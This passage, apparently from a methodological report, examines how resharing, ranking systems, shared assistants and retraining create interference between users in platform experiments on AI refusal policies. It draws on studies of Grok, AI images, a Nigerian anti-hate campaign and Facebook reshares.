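The four views differ first on how far influence travels. The first view assumes that only a user's direct friends can influence that user. The second allows influence from distant users, but usually relies on it fading with distance (approximate neighbourhood interference). Resharing may violate both assumptions, because each reshare can carry an output further from the person who prompted it.

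### How many views lie beyond a given number of steps

The branching process that Cheng and colleagues use for reshares gives a simple test. Suppose that only the person who prompted an output sees it without a share. The first round of sharing then produces *Y* views, one step away, and each later round is *q* times the size of the one before, where *q* is the downstream sharing rate from the fourth view. The fraction of share-driven views more than *s* steps from the original post is then

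$$\frac{Yq^{s}+Yq^{s+1}+\dots}{Y+Yq+Yq^2+\dots}=q^s .$$

If *q* is 0.5, 50% of the share-driven views lie beyond one step and 12.5% lie beyond three. If *q* is 0.9, 90% lie beyond one step and 73% lie beyond three.

In the running example, a full rollout removes 3 reshared outputs per user per week. Suppose the analyst compares users whose sources within *s* steps all have the refusal policy with users whose sources within *s* steps all lack it. The contribution of more distant sources cancels, as in the second view. The comparison therefore gives −1 − 3(1 − *q*ˢ) on average, while the true effect is −4.

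| Label covers sources within | Views beyond, *q* = 0.5 | Estimate | Views beyond, *q* = 0.9 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 50% | −2.5 | 90% | −1.3 |
| 2 steps | 25% | −3.3 | 81% | −1.6 |
| 3 steps | 12.5% | −3.6 | 73% | −1.8 |

For a label based on direct friends to come within 10% of the true effect, *q* would have to be below about 0.13.

The analyst can't widen the exposure label to cover more distant users, because neighbourhoods grow too fast. If everyone has 50 contacts and their circles don't overlap, a user has 50 people at one step, 2,500 at two and up to 125,000 at three. A coin flip for each user will almost never put all of them in the same arm. At *q* = 0.5, one view leads on average to 0.125 views three steps later, or about a millionth of a view per person at that distance. But the analyst doesn't know in advance which of the 125,000 people will matter, and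 their small influences add up.

The same growth weakens the second view's guarantee of precision. If a network has a hundred million users with 50 contacts each, and influence halves with every step, then in the worst case Leung's condition guarantees only about as much precision as an experiment on four independent users.

Using a single *q* for all posts biased the fourth view's estimate for labels, and it can also make influence look more local than it is. In the labels example, ordinary posts had a *q* of 0.2, unlabelled sensational posts had a *q* of 0.8, and each kind supplied half of the first-round views. Pooling all share-driven views gives a *q* of 0.68, which implies that 2% of them lie beyond ten steps. The true figure is about 9%, and nearly all of those are views of sensational posts. If harmful outputs are more sensational than average, a platform-wide *q* is wrong for them.

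Calculating *q* requires a platform's own logs, but the interface test that Cheng and colleagues report allows a rough estimate. When an effect is small and the arms mix evenly, the difference in means for views produced captures only a fraction 1 − *q* of the relative change. In that test, the difference in means was a little over half of the propagation-adjusted estimate, which suggests a *q* of about 0.47. But that difference was not statistically significant, so the true *q* could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

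### Steps in a cascade and distance in the network

The calculation counts reshares, while the first two views measure distance in a network of friends or followers. These can differ in both directions.

If people pass posts only to their own contacts, the network distance can't exceed the number of reshares, but it can be smaller. A picture that goes from Ana to Ben to Carla has been passed on twice, but if Ana and Carla are friends, the network distance between them is one. In a close-knit group, a picture could pass through five people who are all direct contacts of its maker. In such groups, *q*ˢ overstates how far influence travels.

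A recommendation algorithm causes the opposite error. It can show a post to someone far from its maker in the network, who then shares it with friends. The post reaches those friends through a single reshare, though its maker may be six steps away. A platform where most views come from recommendations could therefore have a low *q* and still have influence that barely fades with network distance.

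### A campaign against hate on X in Nigeria

*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* reports an unusually large randomized test of this kind of spillover. The treatment was a video campaign, not a change to a model. In a 42-second video, seven Nigerian celebrities asked people to stop posting hate towards other ethnic groups. The researchers showed it to treated users through advertisements on X between 29 November 2023 and 17 April 2024.

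They selected users without recruiting them, by searching 1.7 billion posts for accounts that had posted, reposted or liked ethnic hate at least twice. They removed a few of the most connected accounts and those with no tie to another eligible account. This left 80,154 users, whom they divided into 4,253 clusters of people who often mentioned or reposted each other, with about 19 members per cluster on average.

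The researchers assigned each cluster to an arm by coin flip, then reversed each user's own assignment with probability 0.18. Without this second step, few treated users would have had mostly untreated neighbours, or the reverse, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of a user's own treatment from the effect of their neighbours' treatment. Some accounts later became inactive or inaccessible, so the analysis covers 73,136 users.

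| Outcome for treated users during the campaign | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All hate posts | −2.5% | 0.032 |
| Original hate posts | −1.3% | 0.033 |
| Hate reposts | −2.6% | 0.021 |
| All posts, hateful or not | −4.6% | 0.030 |
| All reposts, hateful or not | −5.7% | 0.007 |

Only 45.8% of the treatment group received the video, and the researchers estimate that it reduced hate posts by 5.5% among those who did. However, total posting fell at least as much as hate posting, so part of the reduction may be due to people posting less of everything. The researchers also report that about 75% of the effect lasted for the next four months, but that figure is doubtful because it measures how much of any change in a user's posting persisted, whether or not the campaign caused it.

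To look for spillovers, the researchers used a threshold exposure like those in the first view. They weighted each user's ties to other participants by how often the two interacted. A user had high exposure if at least 70% of the total weight was on ties to treated users, and low exposure if at least 70% was on ties to control users. Combining exposure with the user's own assignment gave four groups. The researchers estimated the exposure probabilities from 50,000 simulated randomizations and compared the groups with the Hájek estimator.

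There was no detectable spillover. Among untreated users, those with mostly treated neighbours posted about as much hate as those with mostly untreated neighbours (p = 0.77). Among treated users, their neighbours' treatment made no detectable difference either (p = 0.99). The conclusion was the same with a threshold of 80%.

The researchers offer two explanations. First, only 3.39% of the accounts that participants reposted were in the experiment. Second, many of the network's ties were probably out of date, because the researchers built it from interactions that ended four months before the campaign began. About 78% of the accounts a participant reposted in one month were absent from their reposts the next month. Even among the accounts people interacted with most, the figure was 68%.

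They then looked at 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants often reposted. Participants had supplied at least 37% of each account's reposts before the campaign. The share of treated users in each account's audience varied by chance. The table shows what happened for each additional percentage point in that share.

| Outcome for the 400 accounts | Among participants | Among non-participants |
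|---|---|---|
| Loss of earlier hate reposters | +5.4% (p = 0.013) | +4.5% (p = 0.025) |
| Hate reposts received | −2.9% (p = 0.019) | −2.1% (p = 0.075) |

So these accounts also lost hate reposts from people who had never been eligible to see the video, although that estimate is not significant at the 5% level.

### Little local influence, or the wrong mapping?

One possible explanation for the missing spillover is that people on X have little influence on their neighbours. The researchers lean towards this view. They describe social platforms as increasingly like broadcast networks, which promote large accounts and leave little room for repeated contact between peers. If they are right, an analyst loses little by ignoring friends' assignments.

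On the other reading, the mapping missed the effect because it covered ties between participants, who rarely repost each other. When the researchers instead followed the links along which hate posts travelled, they found an effect that reached people outside the experiment.

The experiment found no spillover, but this is weak evidence for the first reading because the experiment had almost no chance of detecting spillover through reposts. Treated users posted 2.5% less hate, and participants made up 3.39% of the accounts that other participants reposted. If the amount of hate available for a user to repost falls in proportion, treating every participant the user follows would reduce it by less than 0.1%. By comparison, the standard error for the direct effect was 1.2 percentage points.

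The results for the 400 accounts favour the second reading, but the estimated effect is surprisingly large. Treated participants made only 2.6% fewer hate reposts. One additional percentage point of treated audience should therefore reduce participants' hate reposts of an account by at most about 0.07%, even if participants supplied only 37% of its reposts. The estimate is 2.9%, about 40 times as large. Extrapolating to the average account, the researchers get a fall of roughly 53%. Either something on the platform greatly amplified a small change in behaviour, or the estimate is much too high.

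Robustness checks don't settle which it is. The same analysis shows no effect in periods before the campaign, which is reassuring. But when the researchers gave more weight to reposts of more hateful content, the estimated fall in hate reposts shrank to less than 1% in both groups and was no longer significant. The loss of hate reposters held up better, at 2.7% among participants and 2.4% among non-participants.

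How the effect reached non-participants matters for whether it fades with distance. Treated users may have broken chains of reposts and so kept posts from reaching people further along. If so, the non-participants who still reposted should have been less likely to do so after a participant had. The researchers found no such change (p = 0.54) and conclude that X's ranking algorithm probably responded to the lower engagement. The next section covers this mechanism.

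However, this test can miss broken chains because it uses only posts that both participants and non-participants reposted. If a treated user was the only participant who would have reposted something, and didn't, the test excludes the post and misses the break. We therefore can't rule out either mechanism. The four-group comparison wouldn't have detected either one, because it covered only ties between participants. If ranking was responsible, the effect might not have followed ties between users.

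These results are also hard to apply to a refusal policy. The video worked by persuasion, and a small change in what one person posts may well persuade nobody else. A refusal removes an output before anyone can share it, so it affects everyone who would have received the output without having to persuade them. The researchers also prevented the video itself from spreading by withdrawing an advertisement whenever a user liked or reposted it. The experiment therefore measured the spread of a change in behaviour, not how far a picture made by an assistant would travel.

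### How far Grok's replies spread

*Asking Grok* examined a random sample of 169,137 of Grok's public exchanges on X between 7 March and 28 May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no reposts, likes or replies. Nearly 80% of the prompts were replies within an existing conversation, where casual readers are less likely to see them.

The median output gets no reposts, but the total number of views depends heavily on the few popular ones. The median would be zero whether the most popular output got ten reposts or ten thousand, so it doesn't measure how much resharing occurs.

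Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. Grok's replies received an average of 3.74 reposts and 38.8 likes. People's replies in the same conversations received an average of 4.00 reposts, so Grok's were reposted almost as often.

Grok's replies have an average of 3.74 reposts and a median of zero, which suggests a long upper tail. The published 95% confidence interval for the average is ±0.28 reposts, and the dataset contains roughly 400,000 replies. If this is an ordinary confidence interval, the standard deviation must be about 90 reposts. With an average that low, this is possible only if at least one reply had 2,000 reposts or more. It also means that a repost picked at random belongs, on average, to a reply with about 2,200 reposts. A small number of replies therefore account for much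 of the reposting.

Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may favour busy or controversial conversations, so the average for all of Grok's replies is probably lower. Their data don't show how far the popular replies spread through the network, because X credits every repost to the original post, even if the person found it through someone else's repost. Two thousand reposts could therefore come from the followers of one large account or from a long chain of friends.

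Most of these replies were text. In *Asking Grok*, requests for images made up at most 18% of prompts, and both datasets end before the late December 2025 surge in sexualized images. People may share a shocking picture much more readily than an answer to a factual question.

### AI-generated images and video

Newer data suggest that AI images are more likely than other misleading images to become very popular. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 152,000 pairs of X posts and Community Notes up to January 2026. Volunteers write these notes to correct misleading posts. The researchers then used keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned material (genuine pictures with a false description).

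A post counted as viral if its reposts, likes and replies together put it in the top 1% for that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all image posts in the data, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. The ratios were 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned videos.

This popularity came more from likes than from reposts and replies. AI-generated posts tended to get fewer reposts and replies than other posts with similar numbers of likes. AI images might therefore reach large audiences more through recommendations and large accounts than through reshares. But Chrysidis and colleagues combine reposts and replies in one index, so people may have replied less to AI images while reposting them as often as other images. The data also cover only posts that someone thought worth correcting, which excludes most AI images and probably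 most of the unpopular ones.

Older data show that a few accounts post most of this material. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, studied posts about the American election from July to September 2024. They classified about 12% of the images as AI-generated, and about 10% of the accounts that shared images were responsible for 80% of the AI-generated ones. If such accounts reach people mainly through their own followers, most viewers are one step away from the source. A follower-based exposure label would then include the right source, though many users' exposure would depend on the same account.

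Neither study traces who passed an image to whom. Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, tried to do so on Reddit, grouping 5,660 posts from five communities into 1,804 cascades. They used classifiers to identify AI-generated images and misinformation. Cascades with AI images but no misinformation averaged 5.1 posts, those with misinformation but no AI images averaged 2.6, and those with both averaged 27.

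We can learn almost nothing about distance from the reported depths. When Reddit had not recorded a post's source, Chauhan and colleagues linked it to the post that came just before it in the cascade. Ten people who independently copied the same original would therefore appear as a chain of ten. In every category, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if every cascade were a single chain.

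In cascades with misinformation but no AI images, the first repost came after 2,370 hours on average, or about 99 days, which also suggests something other than ordinary resharing. Many of these posts are probably old pictures that someone brought back months later, and a two-week test would miss that kind of spread.

### What a platform would have to measure

We can't tell from the published data whether influence fades quickly enough on any particular platform, but the platform could find out from its own records. For each view of an assistant's output, it would need to know who saw the output, who prompted it, and whether the viewer found it through a share, a recommendation, a search or an account they follow. If the viewer found it through a share, the platform would also need to know who shared it. Cheng and colleagues' estimator already requires most of this information.

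1. Count share-driven views by the number of reshares since the prompt. This shows directly what fraction lies beyond one, two or three steps, without assuming that *q* is the same for every post.
2. For each view, find the shortest path between the viewer and the person who prompted the output, in the same network that the analyst uses for exposure labels. If most views come from people within one step, a friend-based label captures most of the spread, even if the outputs passed through several reshares.
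3. Separate the views that came through recommendations. If they are a large share of the total, neither friend-based labels nor clusters of friends will contain the effect.
4. Repeat all three counts for harmful outputs alone, in ordinary weeks and during a surge. The counts should cover views rather than posts, because most posts go nowhere.

These counts show where outputs went, but not what people would have seen without them. A user who misses one harmful picture may see another in its place. To measure this, the platform could randomly allow or refuse harmful requests, as suggested at the end of the third view, and count all harmful outputs seen by people one, two and three steps from each requester. The difference between allowed and refused requests at each distance shows how quickly influence fades, taking into account any replacement by other posts. With a million requests, even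 a small effect at three steps might be detectable in total, though not for any one viewer.

As with a staggered rollout, the platform could not justify this for severe abuse. It could run the test on milder material, such as misleading but harmless pictures, if it is willing to assume that the two kinds spread alike. It should also match copies of the same image, or a re-uploaded screenshot would count as a new post with no connection to the original prompt.

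## Is dependence between users sparse?

A test can yield very little information even when influence stays close to its source. If 100,000 people follow one account, each is one step away from it, so a label based on direct friends misses nothing. But whatever happens to that account affects all of them, so the platform learns little more from all their outcomes than from one follower's. How far influence travels matters mainly for bias, while the number of users who share the same influences determines how fast the error shrinks as a test grows and whether the confidence interval is valid.

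### Counting dependent pairs

The variance of an average of *n* outcomes is a sum over all pairs of users:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}(Y_i,Y_j).$$

If the outcomes are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, only the *n* covariance terms that pair a user with themselves are non-zero, and the variance of the mean outcome is $\sigma^2/n$. Each pair of positively correlated users increases this variance.

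Suppose a million users take part in a test and 100,000 of them see the same viral output. Whether it exists depends on one coin flip, which decided whether the person who prompted it got the refusal policy. To take the extreme case, suppose the 100,000 viewers share this shock fully, so that their outcomes are perfectly correlated, while the other 900,000 users are independent. The viewers form 10¹⁰ pairs, counting each viewer with themselves, so the variance is

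$$\frac{(10^{10}+900{,}000)\,\sigma^2}{10^{12}}\approx 0.01\,\sigma^2 .$$

The average has the same variance as an average over 100 independent users. Its true standard error is 0.1σ, but the usual formula gives about 0.001σ, so a 95% interval based on that formula would almost never contain the expected average.

| Users who share the shock | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent users |
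|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001σ² | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000002σ² | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001σ² | 9,900 |
| 100,000 | 0.01σ² | 100 |
| Everyone | σ² | 1 |

An audience of about $\sqrt n$ users, here 1,000, is enough to double the variance. A bigger test doesn't help if a tenth of its users still see the same output, because the variance stays at 0.01σ² even with a hundred million users. Partial dependence increases the variance less: if the viewers' outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the test is as precise as one with about 1,000 independent users.

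Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, turn this count into a general condition. They call two users dependent if some user's treatment affects them both, and write $d_{\text{AVG}}$ for the average number of users on whom a user depends, including themselves. When coin flips assign the treatment, the error of the standard estimators shrinks like $\sqrt{d_{\text{AVG}}/n}$. In the example, $d_{\text{AVG}}$ is about 10,000, so $\sqrt{d_{\text{AVG}}/n}$ is again about 0.1.

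Their result requires $d_{\text{AVG}}$ to become negligible relative to *n*. Otherwise, no experimental design can guarantee that the estimate converges. Even when the condition holds, the estimate converges only to the average effect of changing one user's treatment while everyone else's varies as in the experiment. For the global treatment effect, Sävje and colleagues cite Basse and Airoldi's proof that no consistent estimator exists under similar conditions, even if the analyst knows who affects whom. Estimating the global effect therefore requires assuming more than sparse dependence.

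### Shocks that cancel

A difference in means is less sensitive to a shared shock than a single average is. If half of the viral output's viewers are treated, the output raises the average equally in both arms, and the increase cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the platform assigned treatment by cluster and all 100,000 viewers are in one cluster. The variance of the difference is then about 0.04σ², the same as in a test with 50 independent users in each arm. A shock also fails to cancel if it changes the policy's effect, as the craze in the second view did by doubling everything people saw.

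The same cancellation can hide part of the policy's effect. Sävje and colleagues give an extreme example, in which every user's outcome equals the total number of treated users. Treating one more user raises everyone's outcome by 1, and treating all *n* users instead of none raises it by *n*. But if the platform treats exactly half of the users, everyone in both arms has the outcome *n*/2, so the estimated effect is zero with no variance.

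A channel that connects all users causes bias when it responds predictably to the share of treated users. It adds variance when chance events change the policy's effect or influence one arm more than the other.

### Ranking systems that learn from everyone

Ranking can both bias the estimate and add variance. Suppose half of the users get a refusal policy, engagement with one kind of harmful post falls, and the ranking system responds by showing such posts to fewer people. Both arms then see fewer of them, so the difference in means does not capture that reduction. The Nigerian study reports a suspected response of this kind on X. Ranking can also add variance because a chance burst of early engagement may determine what millions of people see.

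Brennan and colleagues measured a closely related channel in a field experiment on a large recommendation system, which Li, Wang and Wang (2025) describe in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. The new algorithm showed treated users a larger amount of recently published content. Control users also began to consume more of it, although their algorithm had not changed. The experiment assigned whole countries to each arm to limit influence between friends, so control users' behavior probably changed because both algorithms learned from the same pool of user data.

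Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Li and colleagues prove this for bandit algorithms, a simplified model of recommendation in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and observes how well that option performs. An algorithm that always picks the option that has performed best so far can get stuck on a mediocre one, because it never tries the others again. In a test with shared data, it learns from the other algorithm's experiments without sacrificing its own performance to run them, and it scores higher than the other algorithm. The platform would then launch an algorithm that performs badly on its own.

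Competition for places in the feed also distorts tests of reach limits. Li and colleagues note that if a platform boosts only 1% of new posts, those posts rank higher than they would if it boosted all of them. Tests of demotion have the same problem. Suppose half of the posts that compete for attention are AI-generated, each post gets views in proportion to a score, and the limit halves the score. If the platform restricts 1% of the AI posts, they get half as many views as the unrestricted ones. If it restricts all of them, they compete with fewer high-scoring posts, and each loses only a third of its views. The 1% test therefore overstates the effect of restricting all AI posts, and restricting more posts while keeping the share at 1% would not change that.

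### One assistant for every user

Some assistants answer in public, as Grok does on X, so treated and control users read the same replies. If a test assigns refusals to the people who prompt, each refusal removes a reply for readers in both arms, and the benefit to those readers cancels out when the arms are compared. The running example has the same bias, but it is stronger here because even strangers read the replies. A very popular reply also adds variance if it reaches the arms unevenly or changes the policy's effect. No published study seems to have measured this channel.

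Platforms also update the assistant for everyone at once. If an update in the middle of a test reduces harmful outputs by the same amount in both arms, it doesn't affect the difference in means, but it would bias estimates from causal message passing, which relies on changes over time. An update can be a bigger problem if the new version already refuses most of the requests the policy targets, because the policy's effect then shrinks for all users together and adding users to the test can't average this out.

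Everyone who uses X's "Explain this post" feature, which asks Grok to give context for a post, gets answers based on the same instructions, so a change to those instructions can affect all users at once. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) audited the feature by running 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, through Grok with X's published instructions. Grok's statements supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. Without the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The audit measured Grok's answers, not their effect on readers.

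Even one person's prompts depend on each other. Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, models conversations in which the user reacts to the model's last reply and the model reacts to the user's last prompt. As conversations get longer, the variance of the estimate falls if the product of these two sensitivities is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one. A platform with a million users who send 50 prompts each therefore can't treat those prompts as 50 million independent observations. Li assumes different users are independent, but acknowledges that this fails if users learn from each other or if the model's answers depend on other people's earlier conversations.

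### Retraining on the model's own influence

If the company retrains its assistant on what people post, the assistant's errors can come back to it through its users. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, describe this with two equations. Written in terms of averages, they are

$$e_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\big[(1-\mu)\alpha\,e_t+\mu\,a_t\big],\qquad a_{t+1}=\gamma a_t+(1-\gamma)e_t .$$

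Here $e_t$ is the average error in what people believe and $a_t$ is the error in the AI's outputs. People get a share $\mu$ of their information from AI, the network amplifies errors by a factor $\alpha$, and people catch or forget a share $\delta$ of those errors each period. The weight $\gamma$ is the share of older data in each round of retraining.

From these equations, errors die out if

$$(1-\delta)\big[(1-\mu)\alpha+\mu\big]<1 ,$$

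and grow if the left side is above one. Suppose that $\delta=0.2$, $\mu=0.3$ and $\alpha=1.4$. The left side is 1.02, so errors grow without limit. Without retraining, the AI's error would stay constant and people's errors would level off, because $(1-\delta)(1-\mu)\alpha$ is only 0.78. The weight $\gamma$ doesn't appear in the condition, so using more old data slows the growth but can't prevent it.

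In a test, both arms would normally use the same retrained assistant. Any benefit a policy has from keeping bad outputs out of the training data would therefore cancel when the arms are compared, which biases the estimate. If the system is near the threshold, a small accident early on could also grow and change the policy's effect for everyone, which adds variance. A test that lasts a few weeks may end before the first retraining and miss both effects. So far, this channel has been shown only in a mathematical model. Bos and Bosi use no data to estimate $\alpha$, and their linear equations describe small errors, so they can't be used to predict how far a growing error would go.

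### AI-edited posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied AI tools that edit people's posts, measuring the tools' bias and modelling how it spreads. They asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted posts in particular directions. For example, they tended to make posts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism.

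To see what this could do to a network, they assumed that each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions in their contacts' posts:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f\big(x_j(t)\big).$$

The parameter $\lambda_i$ measures how stubborn user *i* is, $W_{ij}$ is the influence of user *j*, and $f$ turns a person's opinion into the one in the edited post. In the simplest version, $f$ keeps a weight *m* on the author's opinion and puts the rest on the opinion that the AI treats as neutral. If everyone uses the tool, is equally stubborn, and exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the average opinion shifts by

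$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

times the one-off bias, which is the average change from editing everyone's original opinion once. With *m* = 0.9, this factor is 4.7 for people with little stubbornness ($\lambda=0.1$) and only 0.11 for very stubborn people ($\lambda=0.9$).

They then ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, using the biases they had measured for Google's Gemma 3 model. When 60% of users used the model to edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Simulations on real Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar patterns. However, all the simulations used invented values for users' original opinions and stubbornness, and the largest multiples require users who are easily swayed.

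A user-level test would miss nearly all of this shift. Suppose a platform gives a random half of its users an unbiased editor. In the model, editing a user's post changes what their contacts think but not what the user thinks. Treated and control users read the same mix of posts, so their average opinions would be almost identical, however much opinions would shift if everyone got the unbiased editor. The posts themselves would differ between the two groups, but that difference would roughly equal the one-off bias and leave out the amplification.

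### What a neighbour-based estimate leaves out

Park and Yang show what an exposure estimate recovers when users are affected through a platform-wide channel as well as by their friends. In their model, user *i*'s outcome $y_i(z,s,p)$ depends on the user's own treatment *z*, the treated share *s* of their friends, and a global state *p* shared by everybody. They intend *p* to represent market prices. On a social platform, *p* could be the ranking score that a post needs to get into people's feeds. That score has to settle where the number of qualifying posts matches the number of places, just as a price settles where demand matches supply.

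As the population grows, the marginal policy effect splits into a direct, a local and a global part. With one global state, the formula is

$$\tau_{\text{MPE}}\;\to\;\underbrace{\mathrm E\big[y_i(1,\pi,p^*)-y_i(0,\pi,p^*)\big]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\mathrm E\big[\pi\,\partial_s y_i(1,\pi,p^*)+(1-\pi)\,\partial_s y_i(0,\pi,p^*)\big]}_{\text{local}}\;\underbrace{-\;\xi_y\,\frac{\tau_x}{\xi_x}}_{\text{global}} .$$

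Here $\pi$ is the treated share and $p^*$ is the level at which the global state settles. In the last term, $\tau_x$ is the direct effect of treatment on excess demand, $\xi_x$ is the effect of *p* on excess demand, and $\xi_y$ is the effect of *p* on the outcome. An estimate based on friends' treatments recovers the direct and local parts but omits the global one.

In the running example, the direct part is −1 and the local part is −3. Suppose the refusal policy removes 6 qualifying posts per user, and raising the required score by one point would remove 2. The required score then falls by 3 points to refill the feed. If each one-point drop lets through 0.5 more harmful outputs per user, the global part is +1.5 and the true effect is −2.5. The exposure estimate is still −4, so it overstates the benefit by 60%.

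The platform can estimate the global part if it also varies the required score slightly at random for each user, because it can then measure how the score affects both the outcome and the number of qualifying posts. Park and Yang tested this approach in simulations based on a cash-transfer programme in the Philippines, where the outcome was a standardized measure of children's height. The effects built into the simulations were 0.35 for a family's own transfer, −1.09 through neighbouring households and −0.13 through the price of eggs. The average estimates were close to all three. The total effect was negative, so using the direct effect alone would have given the wrong sign.

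The result has limits for social platforms. It assumes that the global state settles at a single level, which rules out a craze that either takes off or doesn't. It also assumes dense networks. For a hundred million users, the theory requires between 10,000 and about 215,000 friends per user, ignoring constants. As in the second view, the marginal policy effect may differ from the effect of a full rollout.

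### Facebook feeds without reshares

The best-known experiment on resharing assigned treatment to individual users, which leaves some questions unanswered. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, removed all reshared content from the Facebook feeds of a random set of consenting users for three months during the 2020 American election. Facebook had advertised the study to 14.6 million users, and 193,880 consented, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

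The change had a large effect on what people saw. Their feeds contained less political news, and the share from untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, according to Iyer. They clicked and reacted less. Within the sample, they also knew less about the news, presumably because reshares had also brought them reliable news. But Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political polarization or any measure of individual political attitudes.

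This is good evidence about removing reshares from one person's feed. Participants made up fewer than one in a thousand of Facebook's roughly 208 million active American adults, so most probably had few ties to each other, and dependence between them is unlikely to have made the confidence intervals invalid. But they all lived through the same election, which could have affected the results, and a larger sample from the same period would not show whether the effect differs in other years.

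The experiment does not measure the effect of removing reshares for everyone on Facebook. The participants' friends still saw reshared posts and could talk about them, publishers still had reason to write posts that people would reshare, and the ranking system still learned from other users' reshares. These influences reached both arms. If resharing polarizes people mainly by changing what everyone around them talks about, the two arms would have differed little even if the overall effect were large. Iyer describes a similar limit in a companion study, where users given a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds used the normal ranking.

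The null result is consistent with people being stubborn, in which case the model of AI-edited posts predicts little amplification. But it can't confirm this, because the study never changed what participants' friends saw.

### Is dependence sparse enough in practice?

Ordinary tests have a reasonable defence, because Sävje's condition from the second view allows users' specification errors to be large as long as they are not shared. Sävje points out that even a global market can satisfy this condition. Each customer affects everyone else through the price, but by so little that customers' errors are nearly independent. The condition can fail when the market has two possible equilibria and the random assignment can tip it from one to the other. Sävje suggests either isolating parts of the market, so that each reaches its own equilibrium, or choosing a design that almost always leads to the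 same one.

Most AI outputs also reach few people. The median Grok reply has 44 views, and if every output had that many, they would create negligible dependence between users.

The median can be misleading here because the variance depends on the squares of the audience sizes. Suppose there are a million users, 100,000 outputs with 44 viewers each, and one output with 100,000 viewers. The popular output gets only about 2% of the views, but if each output gives its viewers an independent shock of the same size, the popular one contributes about 50 times as much to the variance of the average outcome as all the others together. The @GrokSet data suggest that a few replies account for much of the reposting.

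In an ordinary week, a user-level test probably gives a fairly precise estimate of the direct effect, because most shared shocks cancel between the arms. This argument is much weaker during a surge like the one around Grok, or when the platform assigns large clusters. It also applies only to precision, so it doesn't help with ranking or retraining effects that both arms share.

### Checks for platform-wide dependence

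A platform can look for some of these problems by changing the share of users who have the policy. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) proposes tests for experiments that expand in stages, as many do at LinkedIn. Without interference, the difference in means should stay about the same as the treated share grows. If the treatment helps people compete in a market, the difference usually shrinks, because treated people increasingly compete with each other. The tests are valid even if the analyst knows nothing about how users affect each other.

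However, they can miss the kind of spillover in the running example, where the difference stays at −1 at any coverage. The number of harmful outputs that control users see falls as coverage grows, so the platform has to look at the averages themselves.

Li and colleagues use the overall average to check whether a test points in the wrong direction. If the platform gives more traffic to the version that seems better and overall results get worse, the comparison is probably misleading. In the second view's displacement example, treated users always see 1 fewer harmful output than control users, but the overall average rises from 8 to 9 as coverage grows from no users to all users. The check would detect this, although the proof covers only bandit algorithms.

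Varying coverage between regions, as in a staggered rollout, can measure influence that stays within a region, but not influence through a ranking system or an assistant that learns from all regions together. To measure that, the platform has to change coverage everywhere and compare periods. It then has only as many independent observations as periods, or fewer if effects carry over from one period to the next.

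A platform can check its reported standard error by running tests with identical arms, like the A/A tests in the fourth view. It repeats the test many times and compares the spread of the estimates with the standard error. If the spread is larger, the standard error ignores some dependence. The tests should use the same clusters, exposure labels and weights as the real experiment, because a user-level comparison cancels shocks that a clustered comparison doesn't. They should also cover different weeks. If the platform randomizes the same week's data 200 times, every repetition includes the same viral posts, so the spread doesn't measure how much results vary from week to week. Tests with identical arms also can't detect dependence that arises only when some users have the policy.

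The platform can also calculate the standard error several times, using larger groups of connected users as the units each time. Suppose users belong to communities of 1,000 and outcomes within a community have a correlation of 0.01. Compared with treating users as independent, the standard error is 1.4 times as large with groups of 100 and 3.3 times as large with groups of 1,000. It stays at 3.3 times with groups of 10,000, each made up of ten whole communities, which suggests that most of the dependence lies within communities. If the standard error keeps rising, users depend on people outside even the largest groups, and the interval is still too narrow. But a shock that hits every group equally doesn't make the groups differ, so the standard error can level off even when one event has affected the whole platform.
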